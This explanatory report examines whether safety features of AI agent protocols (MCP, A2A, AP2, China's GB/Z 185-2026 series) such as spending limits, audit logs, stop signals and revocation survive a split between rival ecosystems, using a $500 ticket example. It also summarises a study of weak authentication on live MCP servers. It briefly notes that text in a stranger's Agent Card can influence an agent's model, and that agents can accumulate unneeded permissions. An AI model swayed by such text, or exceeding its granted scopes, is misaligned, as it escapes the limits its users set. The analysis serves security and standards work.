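# Whether safety features survive when AI agent protocols split between rival ecosystems

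## What do agent protocols do, and which parts of them are safety features?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as searching a database, sending an email, placing an order, or passing part of a job to another agent. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages an agent exchanges with software tools or other agents. Without one, developers have to write separate code to connect each pair of systems. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the early internet, when incompatible systems kept networks apart.

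Most of an agent protocol exists so that two systems can understand each other. Its safety features limit harm by checking permissions, recording what an agent did, and providing ways to stop it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Lazar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that protocols and systems outside the agent are needed to shape how it deals with institutions and other parties. Those parties may not share a standard. The protocols that spread first came from American companies, and in 2026 China issued its own national guiding documents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series. A split, or fork, divides one standard or field of use into versions run by different ecosystems. An ecosystem is the companies, users and authorities that build on one set of standards and trust one set of identity issuers. After a split, agents on the two sides might still exchange messages without either side being able to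 enforce the other's limits.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic began in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A company that runs a calendar or ticketing system makes it available to agents through an MCP server. The server publishes a list of tools, and the agent's software (the MCP client) picks one, sends a request and gets a result. In *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, Saboo and Overholt (2026) build a restaurant agent that reads stock levels through one MCP server and emails suppliers through another. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

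Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand a job to another. The agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its web addresses and the credentials it requires. Each job becomes a task with an ID and a state, such as working, waiting for input, completed or cancelled. The agent doing the job is opaque to the client, which sees the card, the task and the result but never the model, tools or plan behind them. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) identifies this opacity as the difference between A2A and MCP. The two protocols often work together, since an agent that receives a task through A2A may call its own tools through MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both since August 2026.

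### A $500 ticket

Suppose a traveller tells her agent, which runs in ecosystem A, to buy a ticket from San Francisco to New York for at most $500. Her agent finds a booking agent in ecosystem B. (PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a similar scenario that Google offered for its own payment protocol, in which a traveller sets a budget and an agent coordinates flights and hotels.) Assume for now that both agents use A2A but their ecosystems trust different identity issuers.

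The two agents first prove their identities to each other. The traveller's agent fetches the booking agent's card and checks the web certificate of the server behind it. The card may also carry a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since the holder of a particular key signed it. The signature does not make the signer trustworthy, and in the second part of the guide Ghumare advises deciding separately whether to trust the signer. The traveller's agent presents a credential, a digital proof of identity or permission. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the booking agent to authenticate every request, but the traveller's agent obtains its credential beforehand, outside A2A. The protocol therefore provides a way to present credentials but does not specify which issuers to accept. If the booking agent recognizes no issuer in ecosystem A, the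 purchase either stops or goes ahead on weaker proof.

The credential is often a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The traveller logs in to an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, or scopes. The server then issues the token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to its requests. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so it is safer if the token expires soon and works in only one place. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server that uses its authorization mechanism to refuse any token that has expired or was issued for a different server.

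Scopes usually name kinds of action, such as reading files, rather than sums of money, so the $500 limit needs another mechanism. The traveller's agent can include the limit in the text of the request, but this works only if the booking agent's model reads it correctly and complies. The limit can also be a setting in the traveller's own agent or a limit on her card, neither of which is shared with ecosystem B. A third option is to send the limit in a signed document, as Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does with its "mandates". In AP2's design, a Payment Mandate holds the budget and goes to the parties that handle the payment, while a separate Checkout Mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. The payment parties can then refuse a $620 charge regardless of how the booking agent interpreted the request.

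Such a document helps only if it has a separate field for the spending limit. The sample code that Saboo and Overholt published for AP2 version 0.1 fills in fields for the allowed merchants, refunds and an expiry time, but the spending limit appears only in a programmer's comment. The later Payment Mandate has a field for the budget.

Authorization means checking whether an agent may do what it asks to do, and within what limits. Buying the ticket involves at least two such checks. The booking agent decides whether this caller may buy tickets, and the payment parties decide whether this purchase fits the mandate. A2A leaves the rules for the first check to the booking agent's developer.

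Suppose the cheapest ticket costs $540. In A2A, the booking agent can set the task's state to show that it needs authorization and explain why. The traveller's agent can then refuse, negotiate or ask the traveller. If the booking agent had handed the search to a third agent, the same request could pass back up the chain one agent at a time. The change of state grants no permission by itself, as Ghumare points out, and a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. MCP allows a similar pause, in which a server returns a question instead of a result and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

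When the ticket arrives, records of the transaction are split among several parties. The A2A task has an ID, a message history and a result. The payment side has mandates and receipts, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats as possible evidence in a dispute. The booking agent's operator has any record of what the agent did with its own tools, since A2A does not expose that activity.

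An audit log is a record of an agent's actions that others can check later. The difficult part is giving them access to it. The booking agent's server may return less message history than the traveller's agent requests, and it may delete a finished task. Ghumare reports that builders complain that each layer keeps its own traces, which makes a request that crosses several layers hard to follow. Model Context Protocol (2026) documents trace identifiers that could help to link these records, but they would not ensure that the records are accurate. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

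### Three kinds of stop

A stop signal is a message that cancels a task, suspends an agent's identity or halts the agent itself. If the traveller changes her mind, she might want any of the three, and each depends on different people.

Cancelling the task is the mildest option. Her agent sends a cancel request, and the booking agent's server attempts to comply but may fail, for example because the task has reached a stage that does not allow cancellation. If the purchase has gone through, the request returns an error and she needs a refund instead. Similarly, under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), an MCP server should stop work on a cancelled request but may ignore the message if it cannot cancel. Her own screen may not show whether the work has stopped. Model Context Protocol's documentation for the MCP Ruby software kit describes newer connections on which the caller's program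 treats a request as cancelled while the server continues to work on it.

Revocation, or withdrawing the credential, works without the booking agent's cooperation. The authorization server invalidates the token before its expiry date, or the bank blocks the payment. That makes revocation useful against an agent that ignores messages. However, some servers check only a token's signature and expiry date and never contact the issuer, so they keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires. Revocation also cannot undo anything the agent did while the token was valid.

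Halting the running agent means shutting down the program, along with any other work it is doing. A protocol can carry a cancellation or notice of a revocation. It could also carry a request to halt, but whether the agent stops depends on its operator, who alone controls the machine. A traveller in ecosystem A does not control the booking agent's machine in ecosystem B, and because she cannot see inside the agent, she could not easily confirm that it had stopped.

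### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

How much of this a stranger can count on depends on the requirement levels in the protocol's specification, which are written as capitalized words. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer may skip only with good reason, and MAY marks something optional. A2A takes these definitions from RFC 2119, which set them for internet standards.

A mandatory rule can belong to an optional part of a protocol. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), every implementation MUST support the base protocol, versioning and the message patterns, but authorization is optional. The rule that servers MUST refuse expired tokens therefore applies only to servers that use the protocol's authorization. Broad principles are weaker still. Model Context Protocol states that users must retain control over what actions an agent takes, but it largely leaves implementers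 to decide how.

Requirement levels can also change over time. MCP's authorization servers currently SHOULD name themselves in their replies, so that a client can detect a reply from the wrong server. The client must reject a reply with the wrong name. If a server sends no name and has never advertised the feature, the client proceeds. MCP's maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a future revision. Until then, clients can still use older servers that don't send a name, but without this check.

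### How a safety feature can fail to survive a split

A split can defeat a safety feature in four ways. The simplest is that one version has the feature and the other does not. If ecosystem B's standard had no way to pause a task for approval, its booking agent would have to decide what to do about the $540 ticket by itself.

A feature can also exist on both sides as an option that nobody turns on. A2A lets providers sign their Agent Cards and recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card, but it requires neither. Two agents can therefore follow the specification and interact without a signature, which leaves the traveller no safer than if the feature did not exist.

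Safety features can also be lost in a gateway, which is software that translates between two protocols or ecosystems. If the receiving side has no field for a spending limit, the gateway can refuse the request, drop the limit, or pass it on as text that the receiving agent may not follow. A gateway that rewrites a signed mandate also breaks the signature, because a signature covers exact content. The receiving side then has to trust that the gateway conveyed the original accurately.

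Some losses of this kind would produce no error message. A2A implementations SHOULD ignore fields they do not recognize, which lets old and new versions work together, but a limit in an unfamiliar field would also be ignored. A provider can prevent some of these losses by marking an extension as required, so that the exchange fails if the client does not support it. Intermediaries can also add protection. MCP's July 2026 release puts the name of the requested tool in a message header, so they can allow or refuse a call without parsing the rest of the message.

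Finally, the two sides can negotiate a protection down to the level the weaker side supports. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping by agents, handles AP2's signed mandates this way. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension becomes active only if both the business and the platform support it, so it is off for any sale where the merchant does not. A downgrade is worse, because the two parties end up with weaker protection even though both support something stronger. In either case, the outcome depends largely on whether the traveller's agent fails closed, refusing to buy when it cannot complete a safety check, or fails open and carries on.

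Comparing two specifications would quickly reveal a missing feature. Unused options, gateways that lose information and negotiations with bad outcomes mostly show up in running systems, where evidence is harder to get.

### What older standards can show

Agent protocols are too new to provide much evidence of what happens to safety features in a split, so much of the evidence has to come from web encryption, email authentication and smartphones. The incentives to adopt a protection in those cases are fairly similar to the incentives for agent protocols. A company that enforces a strict check turns away customers with older software, while other people get part of the benefit. Agent developers already face a version of this choice. A2A's version 1.0 broke compatibility with version 0.3, and the project's sample agent, which Ghumare reproduces, offers every connection in both versions so that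 clients using either one can connect. Website operators had the same reason to keep old encryption running.

The comparison is weaker on whether a protection works after people adopt it. Encryption works if it protects the connection, and a browser checks certificates against fixed rules that wording can't change. Agents, however, act on natural language. The descriptions in a stranger's Agent Card can reach the client's model and may influence what it does. A valid token also can't stop an authorized agent from misreading "at most $500" or buying the wrong ticket.

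Agents also pass tasks along chains. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that even a single MCP deployment can spread authorization over several systems and organizations. A booking agent rewrites the job it receives as new jobs for other agents, whereas the servers that relay an email mostly forward what somebody else wrote. The traveller's limit, the record of her approval and her stop signal have to survive each rewrite, and the older standards offer little guidance on that.

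## Have agent protocols split between rival ecosystems?

By December 2026, agent protocols had partly split. China had begun to give agents identity codes under its own national documents and planned to make the codes compulsory, so agents inside and outside the country were starting to depend on different identity issuers. Message formats had diverged much less. The largest Chinese cloud companies appear to support MCP, and Huawei and Alibaba belong to the foundation that runs it.

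### Fewer protocols outside China

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software in November 2024, and its direct competitors built it into their products within about a year. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) that month, and Anthropic transferred MCP to it. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent framework. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft joined these three companies as top-tier members. Companies that build on MCP no longer depend on a competitor to maintain it, which removes one common reason for writing a rival standard.

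Protocols for delegating tasks consolidated too. IBM Research launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before Google published A2A, which does much the same job. By late August the two teams had joined forces, and IBM's protocol merged into A2A, as Blair and Segal (2025) announced on behalf of IBM and Google in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. By April 2026, A2A had more than 150 supporting organizations, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had integrated it into their cloud platforms, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

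When A2A moved into the AAIF in August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reported that A2A was in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggested the move could make it easier for businesses to choose between AI providers on cost or performance, because the connections would no longer depend on one company's model.

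Use of MCP grew quickly over the same period. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as earlier in the year and slightly below the MCP maintainers' figure. Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers. All these figures come from organizations that promote the protocols. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Similarly, an organization can "support" A2A without running it. Even if MCP's figures are much too high, no figures reported for any other protocol that connects agents to tools come close to them.

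### China's own documents

China's project began before most of this consolidation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and more than 80 companies, universities and other bodies launched a joint initiative to write agent protocols. By December they had a first group of 27 pilot organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. This account comes from a Science and Technology Daily report, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026).

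The policy followed on May 8, 2026, when China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a joint document on developing and regulating agents. It calls for wider use of standards based on the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), the protocol from the pilots. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) described the document as guidelines.

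Most provisions in the May document tell officials to "explore", "encourage", "support" or "study" something, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This wording counts against calling the document "enforceable". The ministries want to explore registration platforms for agents and encourage companies to follow the relevant standards, but no provision obliges a company to adopt AIP. The ministries also support writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but those would be separate documents.

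One passage of the May document goes further, saying that in sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses of agents to permit and to impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Those measures could significantly affect a company, but the passage ties them to existing laws, regulations and security standards. The document therefore indicates where enforcement is coming but doesn't supply most of the rules. For everyday office work and entertainment, it relies on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules.

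The technical series followed within weeks. PlusStd's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the part on identity codes to May 22. The Science and Technology Daily report of June 10 counted eight documents but named only seven subjects. The formal announcement on June 26 gave the number as seven, as did 赵 (2026) in a Xinhua report that day, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reproduces the official list. The table sets each part beside its nearest equivalent in MCP or A2A.

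| Part of GB/Z 185-2026 | Subject | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Each protocol has its own |
| 2 | Identity code | None |
| 3 | Identity management | Ways to present a credential, but no issuer |
| 4 | Agent description | A2A's Agent Card |
| 5 | Agent discovery | A2A, through published cards |
| 6 | Agent interaction | A2A's tasks and messages |
| 7 | Agent tool invocation | MCP |

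China marks mandatory national standards GB, voluntary ones GB/T, and guiding technical documents GB/Z. The series is GB/Z, which has the least legal weight of the three, so press reports that call it "national standards" can easily mislead. Chinese officials chose this form deliberately. SESEC explains that in fast-moving fields, the Standardization Administration of China issues guiding documents first, to build industry consensus quickly, and tightens them later.

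Fan Kefeng, a vice president of the institute that led the drafting, described the series as setting basic principles and a capability threshold for entry, according to 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布，AI进入“协同时代”*. If state buyers or large platforms treat this guidance as an entry requirement, suppliers may have to comply well before the law requires it.

### Why China wrote its own

Chinese officials have given two reasons, and the second is much stronger than the first. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) acknowledges that MCP and A2A had emerged abroad but says they had not produced a unified consensus and did not fully meet industry's needs. If the ministry means that the two protocols compete, it is mistaken, because Jones and Blount's *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026) describes a restaurant's ingredient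 order that uses both.

The ministry has a better case if it means that no international standards body had endorsed either protocol. Geopolitechs reports that the AAIF itself plans to work with the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which write many of the internet's standards, to turn still fairly experimental protocols into globally recognized ones.

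The other reason is identity. Zhu Meina, an official at the Standardization Administration, said that there was no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities, and that China was moving to fill the gap. This is accurate, as the booking example showed. In November, the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS similarly noted in *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) that MCP and A2A leave each business to govern credentials.

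The Chinese documents fill the gap centrally. Under the ministry's description, an identity registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials that the service can later suspend or revoke. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that registration services had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries by late July. A company press release carried by 中华网, *研祥集团签署AIP生态合作倡议，助力智能体互联国家标准落地应用* (2026), says that 38 companies and institutions at a July 21 promotional meeting in Beijing signed an initiative to support AIP.

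The codes are also the part of the series most likely to become law. SESEC reports that the Standardization Administration plans to recruit pilot organizations, collect enough feedback from real use, and then convert the identity code documents into mandatory national standards. SESEC gives no date. More standards will cover auditing agents and trading by agents, but it is unclear whether they will be mandatory. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese standards.

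China also wants the series used abroad. Yicai reports that an English version is already public, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that Chinese officials intend to promote the series in Southeast Asia. SESEC thinks China will very likely refine its protocols at home and then propose them to international bodies such as ISO and the ITU.

### The American initiative

The United States has no equivalent national protocol. Its standards institute, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, three months before China's policy document. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that without trust in agents and ways for them to work together, innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

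NIST's initiative has three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST convenes companies, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while trying to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST works to lower barriers between protocols, and the National Science Foundation pays for the development and security of open-source projects.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identities and develops security evaluations.

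NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out this division of labour. Booth and colleagues' paper on agent identity is part of the same effort. The effort doesn't require companies to do anything, and NIST has not tried to replace MCP or A2A.

Besides its technical aims, the initiative is meant to spread the benefits of agents "across the world" while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST's announcement doesn't mention China, but FDD, a research institute focused on national security, presents the initiative in *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) as a response to Chinese companies' push for global market share. FDD hopes it will let the United States shape how agents develop abroad. Both governments, then, want to lead in international standards bodies, but the United States backs protocols that companies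 have already adopted, while China has sponsored a series of its own.

### Is it a split?

The best argument for calling this a split is identity. Suppose the traveller's agent from ecosystem A, with its OAuth token, contacts a booking agent that follows the Chinese documents. According to the ministry, the documents require the two agents to authenticate each other before any interaction and base access on the result. The traveller's agent has no Chinese identity code, so the booking agent would have to refuse it or accept some other proof. The documents are only guidance for now, so a Chinese company could make an exception, but a mandatory standard might remove that option.

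Such a rule would create what could fairly be called separate ecosystems, even if every agent in the world used the same message format. To operate in China, foreign companies would have to register their agents with a Chinese issuer, which could later suspend or revoke the codes. Operators outside China would have no reason to make their agents recognize those codes unless they decided to trust the issuer.

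Politics also favours a split. FDD reported that Meta bought Manus, a Chinese agent company, in December 2025. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* records that Chinese authorities blocked the acquisition and ordered the parties to unwind it just over two weeks before the May document. It interprets the order as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. The takeover does not directly affect protocols, but a government that sees agent companies this way is unlikely to let foreigners control the registration of agents.

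One argument against a split is that protocols do different jobs, so a national identity code could in principle sit above both MCP and A2A. This holds for the identity parts of the Chinese series, but not for Parts 6 and 7, which do the same jobs as A2A and MCP. If Chinese developers implement those two parts instead of the foreign protocols, messaging will split as well.

Some Chinese engineers expected to combine central identity codes with protocols of American origin. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), from China Telecom, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and two other Chinese organizations, submitted the draft *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* to the IETF in February 2026. In their design, each agent registers, receives an "Agent Identity Code" and gets credentials from a management centre, much as in the national series. The architecture diagram shows A2A between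 agents and MCP between an agent and outside resources. There can be several management centres, with gateways that keep lists of trusted partner domains. An individual draft has no official standing, and this one expired in August, but it does show that people close to the Chinese work saw no technical conflict between the two approaches.

Not all Chinese developers favour central codes. Chang Gaowei, who founded the open-source Agent Network Protocol (ANP) community in China, also co-chairs a W3C community group on agent protocols. The identity system he presents in *AWiki* (常) uses decentralized identifiers, a W3C standard under which users hold their own cryptographic keys, and lets agents on different domains recognize each other without a single registry. ANP dates from 2024, so China had at least two approaches to agent identity before the national series appeared. Yicai's *破解跨域协同瓶颈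 智能体互联平台发布* (2026) reported the October launch in Nanjing of another platform, AXP, which is meant to connect millions of agents over long distances. The article did not mention AIP or the national documents.

Chinese companies have also joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the organization behind MCP and A2A. Huawei and Lenovo became second-tier members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba followed in August, when membership reached 247 organizations, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) announced an AAIF event in China for September. Huawei also helped to draft the national series and took part in the AIP pilots, so it seems to be preparing for both ecosystems. But membership requires little of a company, and when Alibaba joined, it promised expertise without committing to any protocol.

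### What Chinese platforms run

The products matter more than the memberships, but the evidence about them is thin. The most direct report is *MCP 取消了 Session，也把状态这门生意让给了云厂商* (钟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168. It states that the MCP marketplaces of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu's cloud service all adopted the July 2026 version of MCP when it came out, and that Hengsheng Juyuan, a financial data provider, adapted its service on the first day. If so, China's main cloud companies were keeping up with a foreign protocol a month after their own government had announced an alternative.

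The article makes three factual errors, so it may also be wrong about the speed of the upgrade. It dates the release of China's national series to the last week of July, a month too late, describes the AAIF's executive director as MCP's head of engineering, and says that 150 organizations have A2A in production, when 150 support it. Its claim that three MCP marketplaces exist is less likely to be wrong, and it fits with FDD's observation in February that Alibaba was designing its latest products to work with Western agents. The November article from CBINEWS is also consistent with this, since it treats MCP and A2A as the protocols that determine how businesses connect their agents. But it quotes mostly executives at Western software companies, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese businesses use.

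There is less evidence so far that agents are using AIP. The 2,000 identity codes show that registration works, but not how the agents communicate. An agent with a Chinese code could be calling all its tools through MCP. Signatures on an initiative are even weaker evidence. Neither the ministry nor Yicai says how many agents exchange messages through AIP, which would be the most useful figure for judging how far messaging has split.

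An agent protocol governs the messages that pass between systems, regardless of which company trained the model that writes them, so a business can run a Chinese model behind an MCP client or an American one behind an A2A server. Protocols can therefore split while trade in models continues, or stay shared despite restrictions on models.

For a Chinese company that sells abroad, the cheapest option at present is probably to register its agents for the home market and keep using MCP and A2A for everyone else. It could still do this under a mandatory standard that covered only identity codes, but if the standard also covered interaction and tool invocation, the company would have to maintain two versions of its product, with a gateway between them for tasks that crossed the border.

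## Which safety features do the protocols require, and do deployments use them?

A2A's specification requires more safety checks than MCP's, and China's documents appear to have the strictest rules on identity. Many deployments do not use the protections that already exist. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, and 40.55% of them let any client use their tools without credentials. An agent that deals with another ecosystem can count on a protection only if that ecosystem's specification requires it and developers there have built it.

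### What the specifications require

The table gives requirement levels for six safety features. The levels for MCP and A2A come from their specifications, except for MCP's consent rule, which appears in MCP's guidance for its November 2025 version. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's summary of GB/Z 185-2026 rarely uses requirement levels, so the last column mostly shows which features the summary describes.

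The entries for the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), Chang Gaowei's project, are based on two academic analyses. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its identity layer, and *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) covers delegation, consent, logging and revocation. These entries are the least certain in the table because *AgentRFC* expands the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and relies on a white paper that may differ from the current specification.

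| Feature | MCP (July 2026) | A2A (1.0) | ANP | GB/Z 185-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Optional; servers that use authorization MUST validate tokens | Servers MUST authenticate every request; clients SHOULD check the server's certificate; providers MAY sign Agent Cards | Decentralized identifiers; level unclear | Both agents "shall" authenticate before they interact |
| Authorization | OPTIONAL; web servers that use it SHOULD follow MCP's rules | Servers MUST check every operation, under rules the developer sets | Unclear | Access depends on credentials and authentication; level unclear |
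| Limits on delegated permission | With authorization, servers MUST NOT accept or pass on tokens meant for others; clients SHOULD request few scopes | No general limit; a credential that travels along a chain SHOULD work only for the agent that asked for it | No enforced limit | Summary mentions none |
| User consent | Proxy servers MUST obtain consent for each client | No duty to ask; an agent that asks through its client MUST pause the task and SHOULD accept a refusal | No formal rule | Summary mentions none |
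| Logging | Optional; MCP has deprecated its own logging feature | Agents SHOULD keep audit trails for sensitive operations | No rule | Identity codes make agents traceable; summary mentions no log |
| Revocation | With authorization, servers MUST refuse invalid tokens; the issuer's workings are out of scope | Agents SHOULD provide it | No rule | Registration services can suspend, reactivate and revoke identities |

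Most of the rules in MCP's column apply only to servers that choose to use authorization. Servers that run on the user's own computer are supposed to take their credentials from that computer instead. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients and servers SHOULD now name themselves in every exchange, but giving a name doesn't prove identity. Anbiaee and colleagues note that MCP also doesn't require anyone to verify which provider a tool comes from, so an agent connected to several servers may run the wrong provider's tool.

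MCP is strictest about where a token can be used. If the booking agent reaches an airline through MCP, the airline's server must reject any token issued for the booking agent, and the booking agent's own MCP servers may not forward that token. Each step therefore needs its own permission, which limits the damage if one server misuses a token.

The rules on how much a token permits are looser. Under Model Context Protocol, clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. But if a server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, the client is to request every scope on the server's list, which the server is supposed to keep short. When the client later needs another scope, it requests a new token that also covers the old ones, so a long-running agent can gradually collect permissions that its current task doesn't require.

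A2A has more rules that apply to everyone. Its servers MUST check authorization on every operation, including requests to view or cancel a task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, explains that the check comes before any search that might reveal whether a task exists. If the booking agent follows this rule, a stranger can't cancel the traveller's booking or find out that she made one. But A2A lets the developer decide what the check involves, so a booking agent with a very permissive policy could still comply.

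The check also applies to the calling agent, but it may not identify the person behind that agent. Eon, a cloud data company, runs several of its assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon's engineers found A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking. In the ticket example, the booking agent would know which agent had called, but it could not tell from A2A alone that the request came from the traveller. Eon is only one company, and its engineers would choose A2A again.

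China's documents are much more specific about identity. The ministry says that identity checks and permission controls apply at registration, discovery, interaction and tool use, and that each identity code belongs to exactly one agent. The registration service can also suspend an agent and later reactivate it. MCP and A2A have no equivalent, though a suspension might not take effect in other ecosystems. The ministry's account uses the word "shall", but the series is still guidance, so it binds only developers who follow it.

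The ministry says much less about the user. Its description of the architecture includes a "User Domain" that starts tasks and receives results, but mentions no approval step in between. The documents themselves may well contain one. If they don't, a traveller using a Chinese booking agent could be sure which agent she was dealing with but have no chance to approve the $540 ticket before the agent bought it.

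### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its first version, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues trace how the requirements changed. In March 2025, MCP adopted OAuth 2.1 for connections over the web and required clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ensures that the same program starts and finishes a login. The June 2025 version required servers to check that each token was meant for them. The November 2025 version changed the preferred way for clients to identify themselves.

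Zhou and colleagues call OAuth "mandatory" from March 2025, which is easy to misread, since authorization itself is still optional.

The November change concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a client program register automatically with an authorization server that has no record of it. MCP needed something like this because servers deal with desktop applications, code editors and cloud agents from many companies, and nobody could register them all by hand. The drawback is that an authorization server can accept an unknown client. Under the newer method, the client supplies a web address where its details are published, which ties its identity to whoever controls that address.

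The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration but kept it available for older authorization servers. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The same version tightened the rules on issuers, so clients MUST now store credentials separately for each authorization server and MUST NOT use one server's credentials with another.

That last rule makes it harder to send a credential to the wrong place. After a split, it can also make it harder for an agent to work across two ecosystems, because the agent has to register separately with an authorization server in each.

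### What Zhou and colleagues found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 possible MCP servers through two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake.

| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
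| A login through OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key is better than nothing, but only OAuth gives users a standard way to log in and approve a list of permissions. About 70% of the servers therefore had no standard procedure for user consent.

The 40.55% figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database that its operators had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could have queried more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The study doesn't report how many servers were checked, so readers can't estimate how many of the other open servers hold real data. The search engines also miss servers inside private networks, which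 may be better or worse protected.

The researchers then tested servers that use OAuth. Their tests required servers that register new clients automatically, which 1,118 of the 2,428 advertised. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 that didn't need a login, 573 that they couldn't test and seven that behaved abnormally, which left 119. Their software flagged possible flaws, and they confirmed each one by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's data.

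Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the study counts 325 in total.

| Missing or weak protection | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on newly registered clients | 115 | 96.6% |
| Protections for clients that can't keep a secret | 102 | 85.7% |
| Ordinary OAuth checks | 34 | 28.6% |
| Checks that should carry over to a second service | 18 | 15.1% |

(The study's counts for individual flaw types add up to 335, not 325, so it contains a small error somewhere. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall picture.)

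These servers are not a random sample of MCP servers, or even of those with OAuth. The selection favours servers that let strangers register, and registration flaws affected more servers than any other kind of flaw. The 573 untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, whose operators may well be more careful than average. But even without the registration flaws, at least 102 of the 119 servers would have had a problem.

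On 81 servers, the login worked without PKCE or with a weaker form of it, so a downgrade could leave a client and server without the protection even when both supported it. Another result concerns consent. On 72 servers, users got a consent page, as a checklist would require, but it didn't show where the result of their approval would go, which they needed to know.

Another 12 servers used PKCE for the first of two logins but not for the second. The second login occurs when a server connects to another company's service, as 81 of the 119 servers do. These systems all used the same standard, but a gateway between ecosystems could lose a protection in the same way.

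Zhou and colleagues say many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an outsider take over an account. Nine of them now have entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The study measured exposure and did not check whether anyone had been harmed.

### Why developers left the checks out

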